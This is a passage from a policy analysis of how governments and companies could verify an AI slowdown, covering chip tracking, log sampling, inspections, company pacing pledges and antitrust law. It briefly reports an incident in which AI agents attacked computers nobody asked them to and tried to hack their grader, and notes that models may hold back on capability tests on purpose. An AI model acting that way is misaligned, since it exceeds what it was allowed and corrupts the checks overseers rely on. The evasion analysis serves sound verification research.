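Inspectors would start with production and sales records. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips, so these records could show how many chips exist and who bought them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, using public information. About 1.1 million of the rest are in China, and the others belong to smaller or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these but would still leave around a million unaccounted for. If one party held a million chips as fast as H100s, it could finish the 10²⁷-operation run from the breakout example in about a month. However, the missing chips probably have many owners, and governments could demand sales records that outside researchers never see.

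Inspectors would need to know where chips are as well as who owns them, so each data centre would give them a list of its chips and their serial numbers. The inspectors would visit, check a random sample against the list, and install cameras so that nobody could remove chips unnoticed between visits. Scher and Thiergart think governments could set up such a registry and start counting within a year. A successful count would show that the declared chips were in the right place, but not how they were used or whether the operator had left other chips off the list.

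Analysts can search satellite images for undeclared data centres, mainly by looking for their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs a cooling plant that looks out of place on a building of its size. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips resembles that of a hospital or a hotel, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which a computer program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in a sample of satellite images but missed all four smaller ones.

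Electricity records have similar limits. Cryptocurrency mines and some factories draw power steadily day and night, as data centres do. Between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, which is few enough to visit, but 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts. Inspectors would also need the local utility's cooperation, which a cheating government could block.

Detection is even harder if the owner is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could not rule out a concealed site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although hiding the larger number would be difficult. A smaller hidden site is enough to break a lower limit on training. With 10,000 chips, a cheat would need years for the 10²⁷-operation run but only about three days to pass the 10²⁴-operation limit in MIRI's draft treaty.

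For these reasons, Scher and Thiergart would rather track each new chip from the factory to its data centre than rely on finding secret buildings. Future chips could also help confirm their own location by answering signals from servers around the world, since the delay in the reply gives a rough distance. Scher and Thiergart expect this to take two to four years to develop. The main difficulty is protecting the secret key that identifies each chip, because a state that extracted it could make another device answer in the chip's place.

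### Finding out what declared chips are doing

A nuclear inspector can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium. But *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) points out that computations leave no physical trace.

The operator would therefore have to keep a log. For a training run, this would include the data, the settings, the random numbers and copies of the model's weights saved at intervals, so that an inspector could repeat any part of the run. The log would prove nothing unless someone checked it, but it would contain almost everything a rival would want to steal.

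Some checks avoid this problem because they need no access to the code. Chips that train a large model together must exchange enormous amounts of data, while a small group of chips can run a finished model and send out only text. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing data centres into pods of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each pod and slow ones between pods. Inspectors would examine the network equipment and watch it by camera to confirm that the pods are not training a large model together. Governments could probably introduce this system in less than a year. At H100 speeds, one pod alone would need about 600 years to perform 10²⁷ operations, but only about seven months to perform 10²⁴. The method would become less reliable as developers learned to train over slow connections, and it would hamper some legitimate work, such as generating video.

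Inspectors could also record network traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes doing this on the link between a data centre and the outside world. Inspectors could compare the recordings with the operator's log, but the recordings would not reveal undeclared chips elsewhere. Devices that recorded traffic between individual chips would show much more, but Baker and colleagues warn that engineers would have to redesign proprietary hardware beside the chips or in the same package to install them.

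Inspectors could also monitor power use. They could inspect the code once, record the chips' pattern of power use during approved work, and later check only that the pattern stayed the same. Scher and Thiergart think that without the initial code inspection, an operator could disguise forbidden work at modest cost.

### Re-running the work

The most direct way to check a log is to repeat some of the work in it and compare the results. To do this without giving the model to a rival, Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both parties would build and guard together. While the operator's chips work, the system produces cryptographic commitments, which are short codes calculated from the data. Any change to the data would change the code, but nobody can recover the data from the code. The operator later sends the encrypted data to the neutral data centre. Machines there check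 that the data match the earlier codes, repeat the selected work, and send the two governments only a pass or fail result.

The operator must not know in advance which pieces the inspectors will choose. *SciCheck* (2026), a method for checking that scientists really trained the models they report, shows how to arrange this. The scientist divides a training run into short segments and publishes a commitment to all of them. A random number generated afterward determines which segments the checker repeats, so the scientist learns the choice too late to fix those segments.

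Suppose a fraction f of the entries in a log conceal illicit work, and inspectors re-run k entries chosen at random. The chance that one sample misses the illicit work is 1 − f, so the chance of catching at least some of it is

1 − (1 − f)^k.

| Illicit share of the work | 50 samples | 300 samples | 3,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 39% | 95% | Almost 100% |
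| 0.1% | 5% | 26% | 95% |

The formula assumes that the log covers everything the chips did, that each entry represents the same amount of computing, and that the operator can no longer change the log when the inspectors choose their samples. It also assumes that a re-run always exposes an illicit entry and that there are far more entries than samples. Under these conditions the size of the log doesn't matter, so 300 samples are as informative for a huge data centre as for a small one.

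The number of samples inspectors need depends on the size of the forbidden run. At the speed used earlier, 100,000 chips perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations a year. A secret run of 10²⁷ operations would take up 79 percent of that, and inspectors would have a 96 percent chance of catching it with two samples. A run of 10²⁴ operations would take up less than 0.1 percent, and inspectors would need about 3,800 samples for a 95 percent chance of catching it.

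Imperfect tests lower these chances. If a re-run exposes an illicit entry only half the time, 300 samples give a 78 percent chance of catching a cheat who misuses 1 percent of the work, compared with 95 percent for a perfect test.

The weakest assumption is that the log is complete, since a cheat could leave the illicit work out. Inspectors would have to add up the declared work and compare it with the amount the chips could have done. Honest operators leave gaps between the two as well. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a training run that officially took 10²⁵ operations although the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵, because they repeated some calculations to save memory. Unless inspectors can account for the repeated calculations, a third of the chips' work is open to doubt. Scher and colleagues' MIRI treaty would require operators to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not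 verify, and inspectors would confirm that they stayed off. This is reliable, but expensive if the chips were serving paying customers.

### False alarms

Taking more samples also produces more false alarms. If 1 percent of honest entries fail to match when inspectors repeat them, 300 samples have a 95 percent chance of producing at least one false alarm at a compliant data centre. If only one in 10,000 fails, the chance falls to 3 percent.

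Honest mismatches occur because chips round their results. Adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order depends on the hardware and software. But in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) found that finished models running on Nvidia chips gave exactly repeatable answers in nearly all the setups tested. To reproduce an answer, the inspector needs to know the type of chip, the exact weights, how the operator divided the work among chips, the software versions, and how many requests the chips handled at once. Cankaya also wrote a program for ordinary processors that reproduced, bit for bit, a small model's calculations on four types of Nvidia chip.

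Checking would then be exact and require little computation. In Cankaya's example, an operator misreports 0.1 percent of its records, and checking 3,200 samples gives a 96 percent chance of detecting it. Tens to hundreds of ordinary processors could do this for a data centre of any size. But the experiments covered only running finished models. In training, the order of some operations can vary between runs, although developers have alternatives that avoid this and already tend to prefer them.

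Power measurements are more likely to cause false alarms. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tested whether the current flowing into a chip matched the work its operator had declared. The check worked when the inspectors' reference recordings included every declared kind of work. When one was missing, honest work could set off the alarm, or a real violation could go undetected. Hidden training, honest training and work unrelated to AI also received nearly the same score. An alarm therefore meant that the work did not match the recordings, which is a reason to investigate but not proof of forbidden training.

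Since inspectors will often have only suspicions, Baker and colleagues suggest responding in stages. Inspectors would first ask for an explanation, then investigate the site and demand closer monitoring. If doubts remained, they could call for a temporary shutdown or partial penalties. An honest operator could clear itself early, though a dishonest one could use the same steps to gain time.

### Testing the models

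Tests can measure a model's capabilities more directly than a count of operations can, so Scher and Thiergart think the tests could help rivals reassure each other that progress is slow. The inspector would receive the test results, and perhaps permission to run further tests, but not the weights.

The inspector has to know that the model in the test is the one the developer uses. A chip can calculate a code from the weights and software during the test and again during normal use, and matching codes show that nobody has substituted a weaker model. With a feature called confidential computing, the chip could run a program that both sides have approved without letting the developer see the test questions or the inspector see the weights. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted such tests with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined.

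Nvidia did not design its version of confidential computing to withstand advanced physical attacks, and under an agreement between states, the chips would be in buildings controlled by the state suspected of cheating. Scher and Thiergart estimate that it would take one to four years to make the comparison between tested and deployed models reliable.

Good security would not improve the tests. A model that passes a test for a dangerous capability has that capability, but a model that fails may have it too, because the testers may have asked in the wrong way, or the developer or the model may have held back on purpose. MIRI's *Summary*, a plain-language account from March 2026 of Scher and Thiergart's study, notes that AI capabilities were still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them. Slower development might let them catch up. Until then, tests could show that a party had crossed a capability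 limit but could not prove that it had stayed below one.

### Looking for undeclared projects

None of these methods can check a log or a model that inspectors do not know about. To find secret projects, inspectors would have to rely partly on people who know about them, and frontier models have usually involved many people. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, excluding most of the staff who built and ran the data centres.

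The sampling formula gives a rough estimate of the chance that someone would report a violation. If each of 287 people independently had a 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 94 percent. With 20 people, it would be 18 percent. A state running a secret project would choose loyal people and watch them closely, so the real chances would be lower. They will also fall as AI takes over more of the work and projects need fewer people.

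An agreement could make it safer for employees to report violations. Baker and colleagues suggest showing employees some of their employer's declarations, so that they can spot false ones, and giving them regular private meetings with inspectors. If everyone attends these meetings, anyone with something to report does not stand out. Governments could also reward reports, and Scher and Thiergart suggest guaranteeing asylum as well. Inspectors could interview other staff and look for contradictions, keeping to agreed questions to protect trade secrets.

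Spies, intercepted messages and hacking do not depend on the suspect's cooperation. Intelligence has often been decisive in nuclear inspection. In 2009, the United States, Britain and France revealed that Iran was building an underground enrichment plant near the city of Qom. But a government may be unwilling to reveal how it knows about a violation, and other countries may not take its word. A tip is most useful when it leads to an inspection everyone can accept, so the agreement would need to let inspectors visit undeclared sites at short notice.

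### Combining six kinds of check

Baker and colleagues group these methods into six layers. Inspectors could in principle use any one layer for all four of their tasks, so one layer could catch what another missed.

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips sign records of the work they do | A state might break them, and the only repair might be to replace the chips |
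| Network taps | Devices log samples of the data that chips exchange | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors compare measurements with declared work, and re-run samples | Small violations disappear in the margin of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Success depends on how many people know, and on their loyalty |
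| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for contradictions | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Governments use agents, intercepted messages and hacking | Other countries cannot easily check the evidence |

If three layers of verification each had a 50 percent chance of catching a violation, and failed independently, together they would catch it 88 percent of the time. One layer can also make another harder to evade. A state that wanted to tamper with its chips would need engineers to do it, and any of them might reveal it. But the layers can fail together, especially if a government controls both the chips and the people.

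The last three layers are largely ready. The first three still need years of development, and their cost depends heavily on the design. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Attaching sensors to existing chips should be far cheaper, though precise measurement might require millions of sensors. Using one sensor per rack would cost less but leave a larger margin of error.

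Harack and colleagues test verification against four pessimistic assumptions: developers can train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, algorithms may improve rapidly, armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and an agreement might have to cover even that work.

Apart from their doubts about rules for AI in weapons, they conclude that states could verify many kinds of agreement without speculative technology, although some would require a large investment in new equipment. They also conclude that governments can give themselves better options later by acting now, for instance by funding research and keeping AI data centres away from sensitive military sites.

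Existing hardware is enough for only some of these agreements. Governments could already verify that they were pooling money or computing power for a shared project. They could also share chips or knowledge, if the giver accepted the risk of misuse. Governments could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but Harack and colleagues describe two ways to make that possible. One would use confidential computing features already built into leading chips. The other would add new devices to data-centre networks. Designing and installing these devices might take only months, although Harack and colleagues acknowledge many open questions about cost and timing.

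### Whole-lab inspection

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (AI Frontiers, August 2026) argued that governments do not need to wait for any of this equipment. Under its proposal for whole-lab inspection, American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could enter offices and data centres, question staff, and have read-only access to the companies' messages, work records, code and records of computer use. Anthropic's chief executive has proposed embedded evaluators, who would have similar access but would not work for a rival state.

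AI companies already record most of what inspectors would need. They keep logs of experiments to track their computing costs, and many record employees' screens and keystrokes. Inspectors could use AI agents to search this material and then examine anything suspicious themselves. They could start with the jobs that used the most computing power and check whether each was research into more capable AI. This would let them enforce rules that they could not enforce by counting chips, such as a limit on how long AI agents may do research without supervision or a ban on training AI for certain skills.

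The claim that this needs no new technology is largely right for known companies. Scher and Thiergart find that more access can often make up for missing technology. For example, an inspector who can read the code does not have to infer its purpose from a power meter. Harack and colleagues disagree about what is possible today because they require a system that protects even military secrets, which AI Frontiers does not. They therefore differ mainly on how much secrecy the two governments would give up.

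AI Frontiers replies that states would give up little, because they can already steal AI companies' secrets by hacking or by recruiting employees. That may be true of many individual discoveries, but an inspector could legally read everything and ask the engineers to explain it, whereas a thief gets only fragments and risks being caught. The leading country would also lose more than its rival. If the agreement later collapsed, the American lead of six to nine months might be gone, and American negotiators would know this before signing.

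The loss of secrets would also make hidden sites more dangerous, because an inspecting government could use its rival's best methods in its own secret data centre and reach the forbidden capability with fewer chips. AI Frontiers expects chip makers' sales records, satellite images and electricity use to reveal any large project. Koopmanschap and Barten's figures suggest that this is reasonable for very large sites but not for concealed ones with 10,000 chips. Inspectors at known companies might notice missing researchers or chips, but a state could staff a secret project with people who had never worked at those companies.

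The two governments could reduce these risks by letting inspectors see records of computer use first, and code only when something looked wrong. The inspectors would miss more, but the companies would lose fewer secrets. AI Frontiers itself presents whole-lab inspection as a stopgap until better technology is ready. Inspection is most convincing in that role, since inspectors could start work while engineers built the neutral data centre and tested the sensors.

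### The experience of nuclear inspectors

AI Frontiers compares its plan to the American and Russian inspectors who entered each other's bases and counted warheads by hand. They had much narrower access than the plan would give. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors checked the declared stocks, watched the two sides destroy almost 2,700 missiles, and could return to declared sites at short notice.

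American inspectors kept a permanent watch outside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk. The factory still made a permitted missile, one stage of which closely resembled part of a banned missile. The inspectors could measure large vehicles and containers as they left and look inside some of them, but they had no right to enter the factory. Scher and Thiergart suggest a similar watch at the gates of data centres to stop anyone removing chips. It would be less useful for keeping a finished AI model inside, since the model can be sent out over a cable.

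The INF Treaty was also easier to verify than most AI limits would be because it banned a whole class of weapons, so finding one hidden missile would have proved a violation. The START treaty of 1991 and its successor, New START, limited long-range weapons without banning them, so inspectors had to count them. New START allowed each side 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, inspectors chose a missile and their hosts showed them how many warheads it carried, often with covers hiding the design. Inspectors did not count warheads in storage. These inspections were much more like checking a random sample of chips against a list than reading a company's code.

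The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) faces a problem closer to that of AI inspectors, since it checks that countries do not turn a useful civilian technology into weapons. Its inspectors compare a country's records with their own measurements, and use seals and cameras to cover the time between visits. They also examine the design of nuclear plants and visit during construction to look for hidden rooms or pipes, a practice that Baker and colleagues suggest copying for data centres. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb and aims to detect the loss of that much separated plutonium within a month, a deadline based on its estimate of how quickly a state could turn the material into a weapon. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse doubt that anyone can yet make such estimates well for AI, because new capabilities are so hard to predict.

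In the 1980s, Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme, partly at a site that IAEA inspectors regularly visited. The inspectors carefully checked the material Iraq had declared, but they had no right to inspect anything else, and they learned the extent of the programme after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA then developed the Additional Protocol, which requires countries that accept it to report more and give inspectors access to more places. An AI agreement that let inspectors see only declared data centres would repeat the earlier mistake.

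In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) compared 24 tools used by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) with possible equivalents for AI. For each tool, Krawec considered the technical difficulty, the institutions required, the political support and the time needed. The IAEA checks whether governments' reports, its own inspections and other sources, such as news, scientific papers and information from third countries, agree with one another. Krawec recommends doing the same for AI.

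The paper discusses three of the tools in detail. Krawec rates a public database of open information about AI as highly feasible, because independent researchers could build it without anyone's permission. The IAEA's comparable database gathers new material twice a day, and each analyst spends five minutes to an hour a day sorting it. Voluntary reporting by AI companies gets a medium rating. Companies already publish reports on the abilities and risks of new models, but they decide what to include. A compulsory inventory of the hardware in every data centre gets a low rating, because no international body has the power to demand one. Yet inspectors would first need such an inventory to enforce a limit on computing.

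## Companies: pledges to slow down and the law on collusion

A company can admit inspectors or limit its own work without waiting for a treaty, although no international body can demand an inventory of its chips. Several AI companies have promised to do one or the other since 2018, and they have increasingly made these promises conditional on what their rivals do.

### How the pledges came to depend on rivals

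OpenAI's 2018 charter contained an early conditional pledge. OpenAI promised to stop competing with another project and help it instead, but only if that project shared OpenAI's values, took safety seriously and came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did. The charter defined artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

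Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 depended much less on what rivals did. It sorted models into safety levels and set protections for each. Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models whenever the protections fell behind. Competition could justify breaking that promise only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe seemed imminent.

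Anthropic widened the exception in October 2024. Under the revision, it might lower its own requirements if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections. Anthropic reasoned that it would then be adding little to the total risk. If it did lower them, it would have to acknowledge that risk publicly and press the US government to regulate. OpenAI gave itself a similar option in April 2025.

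In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the general promise to pause. The third version of its policy separates the steps the company will take whatever others do from those it recommends to the whole industry but may not take alone. Anthropic still promises to publish regular reports on the risks of its models and to submit some of those reports to outside reviewers. It also says it would delay a dangerous model if it had a significant lead.

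Anthropic's 2026 policy releases it from its promise if a rival is close behind, where the 2023 policy did so only if a rival threatened a catastrophe. By Amodei's account, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the promise to delay will seldom apply for long. A reasonable defence of the change is that if only the careful developers stop, careless ones will build the most powerful models, and that a promise a company would abandon under pressure protects nobody. But competitors must now guess how Anthropic sees its own lead, when the earlier promise gave them some reason to think it would stop at a known point.

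### An offer to stop if others stop

Four months later, in June 2026, Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, a report that describes the conditions under which the company would stop and presents evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, compared with a few percent before February 2025. Anthropic also regularly tests how much a model can speed up a program that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

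The models' judgement was less impressive. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had made an unhelpful choice and asked its models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, judged the best model's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time. In 127 cases where the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20 percent of the time.

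The report then says "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if systems existed to check that developers elsewhere had really slowed down, and if the other developers at or near the frontier also verifiably slowed down or paused. Those developers would have to include well-resourced labs in several countries. A single company could pause immediately, but according to the report this would mainly change which company was in front.

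This is closer to a forecast than a promise, because Anthropic says only what it expects to do. Anthropic names the condition and the kind of evidence required, but omits two other parts of a conditional commitment: the size of the slowdown and the response to cheating. According to the report, a credible pause would also need rules for what triggers it, what lifts it and who settles disputes. No rival can accept the offer until someone decides these points.

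In July, a statement signed by employees across the industry gave the idea broader support. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a saved copy of the list of signatories, lists 1,134 people as of 28 July, and the total later passed 1,300. Anthropic employed 533 of the 1,134, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind, Google's main AI lab.

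Nearly half of the signatories worked for the company that had already made the offer, and 267 signed anonymously. Signing also did not commit their employers to anything. Still, the list shows that support for pacing extended to people who run research at several competing labs. That support may also matter for verification, since an agreement would rely partly on staff to report violations.

### Amodei's plan

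On 12 September 2026 Amodei published a plan for pacing the whole industry. One reason was that AI research was accelerating. The other was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computers nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents also tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei feared that in as little as six months a similar swarm might be able to take over the whole internet through a lasting network of hijacked computers, causing damage that could run to hundreds of billions of dollars.

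Amodei had seen little point in earlier calls for a pause. In 2023, models were too weak to act coherently or deceive people in any significant way, so researchers could have learned little from them about controlling such behaviour. The models of 2026 do behave this way, so researchers could use extra time to study how to control it.

The plan has three steps. First, companies would give embedded evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. AI companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law was an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, especially China. Amodei committed Anthropic only to the first step.

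In November, Amodei proposed five principles for an American law. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) lists them as risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or organisations they licensed would test the models, and the government could block any release or training run that posed an unacceptable risk.

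The speed limit would be a waiting period. For perhaps 60 to 90 days after developing a significantly more capable model, a company could not use it to improve the next generation, and an agency could extend the wait. This would avoid having to define how much AI research is too much, but inspectors would still have to decide when a model was significantly more capable and what counted as using it for research.

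According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have followed every rule. Mowshowitz agrees on both points but thinks even the best current practice at AI companies, including Anthropic, falls far short of what superintelligence would require.

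The table separates what Anthropic has undertaken by itself from what it is asking others to do.

| Measure | What Anthropic is doing now | What depends on others |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | It has begun working with them | A law requiring them at every frontier company |
| Waiting period for research use | 14 days for each model that advances the frontier, as an experiment | A legal minimum of 60 to 90 days |
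| Pace of training | It has delayed one pretraining run by at least six weeks | Common limits among companies |
| Release of models | It has paused launches of new frontier models | Government power to block dangerous ones |
| Coordination with China | Nothing it can do alone | An agreement between governments |

No law requires Anthropic to take the measures in the middle column, and the company has already withdrawn one pledge to pause. Lying about the measures has become somewhat riskier since its shares began trading, which Lotz notes was less than two weeks before the November essay. American law lets investors sue a listed company for false statements that matter to its value, but it does not generally stop a company from openly changing its plans.

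### What the other companies accepted

Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all agreed with the September essay within hours. Trent, a critic of Anthropic, thinks the word "frontier" in such appeals protects the companies already there from competitors. Karpf also doubts that the industry should regulate itself, but agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse.

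Until someone proposes a date, a company gives up nothing by agreeing that everyone should slow down. The companies took on more specific duties on 29 September, when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists among the signatories Sundar Pichai for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Jensen Huang signed for Nvidia, which sells chips to the others.

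The two-page text says that companies which train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

- Internal controls watch a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and are also meant to stop models from breaking into other systems.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems they reveal.
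- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Banks and other large companies organise their financial controls in much the same way. The arrangement can expose a company that ignores its own rules, but the company writes most of those rules itself. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, and according to the text, Congress might one day turn the measures into law.

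The accord creates no new legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a continuation of American self-regulation. The administration had stated a preference for this approach, and the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). The Cato Institute, which generally opposes regulation, welcomed the accord as a path to industry standards but considered other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered (Londono, 2026, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*).

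Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that the companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. Outsiders can check whether a company has met these deadlines, which improves on a general promise to be responsible.

The accord is very limited as a form of arms control, however. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI accepted audits, but the accord committed none of them to train more slowly, delay a model or match Anthropic's waiting period. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A company could satisfy all four layers while racing as fast as it liked, provided its controls kept up.

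### What embedded evaluators can verify

An outside evaluator ordinarily tests a finished model for a few days or weeks and sees only what the company chooses to provide. In Amodei's plan, an embedded team from an organisation such as METR would stay at the company to check whether it followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished models. Amodei calls embedding evaluators the key step for making any promise about pace verifiable, because rivals would otherwise have only the company's word.

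How much the evaluators could confirm depends on the promise. A delay in pretraining would be fairly easy to check because a frontier run occupies a great many chips for weeks and would show up in the company's own records of computer use. The 14-day waiting period would be harder to check because the new model already exists, hundreds of people may have access to it, and its use in AI research is hard to distinguish from other programming. Evaluators would need to search the model's usage logs and talk to the researchers. Evaluators at one company could not tell whether another had slowed down, so each company in an agreement would need its own team.

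An evaluator inside the company could also compare its public safety reports with the evidence behind them, and notice if the company had left out an unfavourable result. But more access does not improve the science behind the safety tests, so an evaluator can confirm that a company ran them without being able to say that they are good enough.

Evaluators also depend on employees speaking openly to them. If a company alone decides what its staff may tell an evaluator, employees will be careful about what they say, and the evaluator may never hear of a violation. But the company has a legitimate interest in protecting its secrets, and an employee could misuse a channel to an evaluator. An agreement could give staff a written right to speak to evaluators and have an outside body settle disputes about it.

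Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside large banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. American bank supervisors can order a bank to change its practices, fine it or remove its executives, whereas an AI evaluator such as METR can publish a critical report. Amodei's November principles partly answer this objection because they would make evaluators compulsory and let the government block a dangerous model, but they would require a law that Congress has not passed.

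### Why a slowdown can be an illegal agreement

The second step of Amodei's plan, in which companies agree on limits, faces a legal obstacle that the first does not. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids businesses from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Judges treat a few kinds of agreement, including those between competitors to fix prices or restrict output, as illegal without examining their effects. They judge most others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

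An agreement to delay better models could look like a restriction of output, since customers would wait longer for them. The companies would save money because none of them had to hurry. In the contest for a prize of 100, a cap raised each rival's net gain from 25 to 46. A supporter of arms control sees that increase as avoided waste, but a prosecutor could present it as the motive for a cartel.

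A company convicted of a criminal antitrust violation can be fined up to $100 million, or twice the gain or loss from the offence if that is more. Executives face up to ten years in prison. Customers can sue for three times their losses, and a single member of the conspiracy may have to pay the damages that all of them caused.

Good intentions are a weak defence against a charge of collusion. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety. It reasoned that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and that engineers who wanted an exception should ask Congress for one. AI companies that agreed to slow down because racing was dangerous would be making a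 similar argument.

In 1969 the Justice Department accused the four largest American carmakers of conspiring since the 1950s to hold back the development and installation of pollution controls. They had shared their patents and, according to the complaint, agreed that none would introduce the equipment before the others. The companies settled without admitting guilt. AI companies that agreed to slow down would be delaying something they considered dangerous, rather than equipment that made their products cleaner. But the case shows that the government can treat a joint decision to innovate more slowly as an antitrust violation, even if the companies have not fixed prices.

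### When a conditional promise becomes a conspiracy

A company that slows down alone breaks no antitrust law, even if it hopes others will follow. Competitors may also watch one another and independently make the same choice. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that parallel behaviour does not by itself prove an agreement.

A conditional commitment is more likely than a simple promise to count as an agreement between competitors. If a company says that it will pause provided its rivals pause, and they then do, a court could infer that the rivals accepted an offer, even if the companies never met or signed anything. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of two cinema chains sent eight film distributors a letter that named all eight as recipients and demanded the same restrictions on showing films at cheaper cinemas. The Supreme Court found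 a conspiracy because each distributor knew that the plan needed the others' cooperation and took part in it.

A clear condition, a common starting date, shared evidence of compliance and a penalty for cheating would make a pause trustworthy, but they would also help an antitrust plaintiff, because they all show that the parties depended on one another. The companies could reduce this legal risk by making only vague public statements, but their rivals would then have little to rely on.

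The legal risk varies across the proposals. A company can hire its own evaluator without consulting anyone. If companies jointly wrote a standard for testing dangerous models, a judge would probably weigh the benefits, particularly if each company remained free to exceed the standard and to decide when to release its models. Exchanging detailed plans for future models or agreeing on release dates would be much riskier. A court could treat the shared auditor that Alaga and Schuett favoured as the centre of a conspiracy, even if the companies never spoke to each other.

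The companies would have serious arguments in their defence. They could argue that delaying a product that might cause a catastrophe is different from simply delaying a better product, and that rules that make dangerous products safe can increase demand for them. Courts have also accepted restraints that make a useful joint activity possible, as sports leagues need rules about who plays whom. A narrow agreement, for example to postpone training until a shared security test is passed, would fit this reasoning better than a general agreement to slow progress. But no company can be confident of winning, and one that loses may already have paid for years of litigation.

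### Whether to grant an exemption

Leading AI companies have asked for an exemption from antitrust law so that they can coordinate on safety. Amodei's September essay had acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were legally challenging and would need government support. The Trump administration dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out. The chair of the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal antitrust agencies, was also doubtful.

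Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and argue that safety talks should be structured differently. Their suspicion is reasonable, because a handful of companies that could lawfully discuss the timing of new models might also find it easier to raise prices, divide up customers or write safety standards that only they could afford to meet. Even a rule with a good purpose can entrench the leading companies. The 1971 ban on cigarette advertising, for example, may have protected the leading brands from newcomers.

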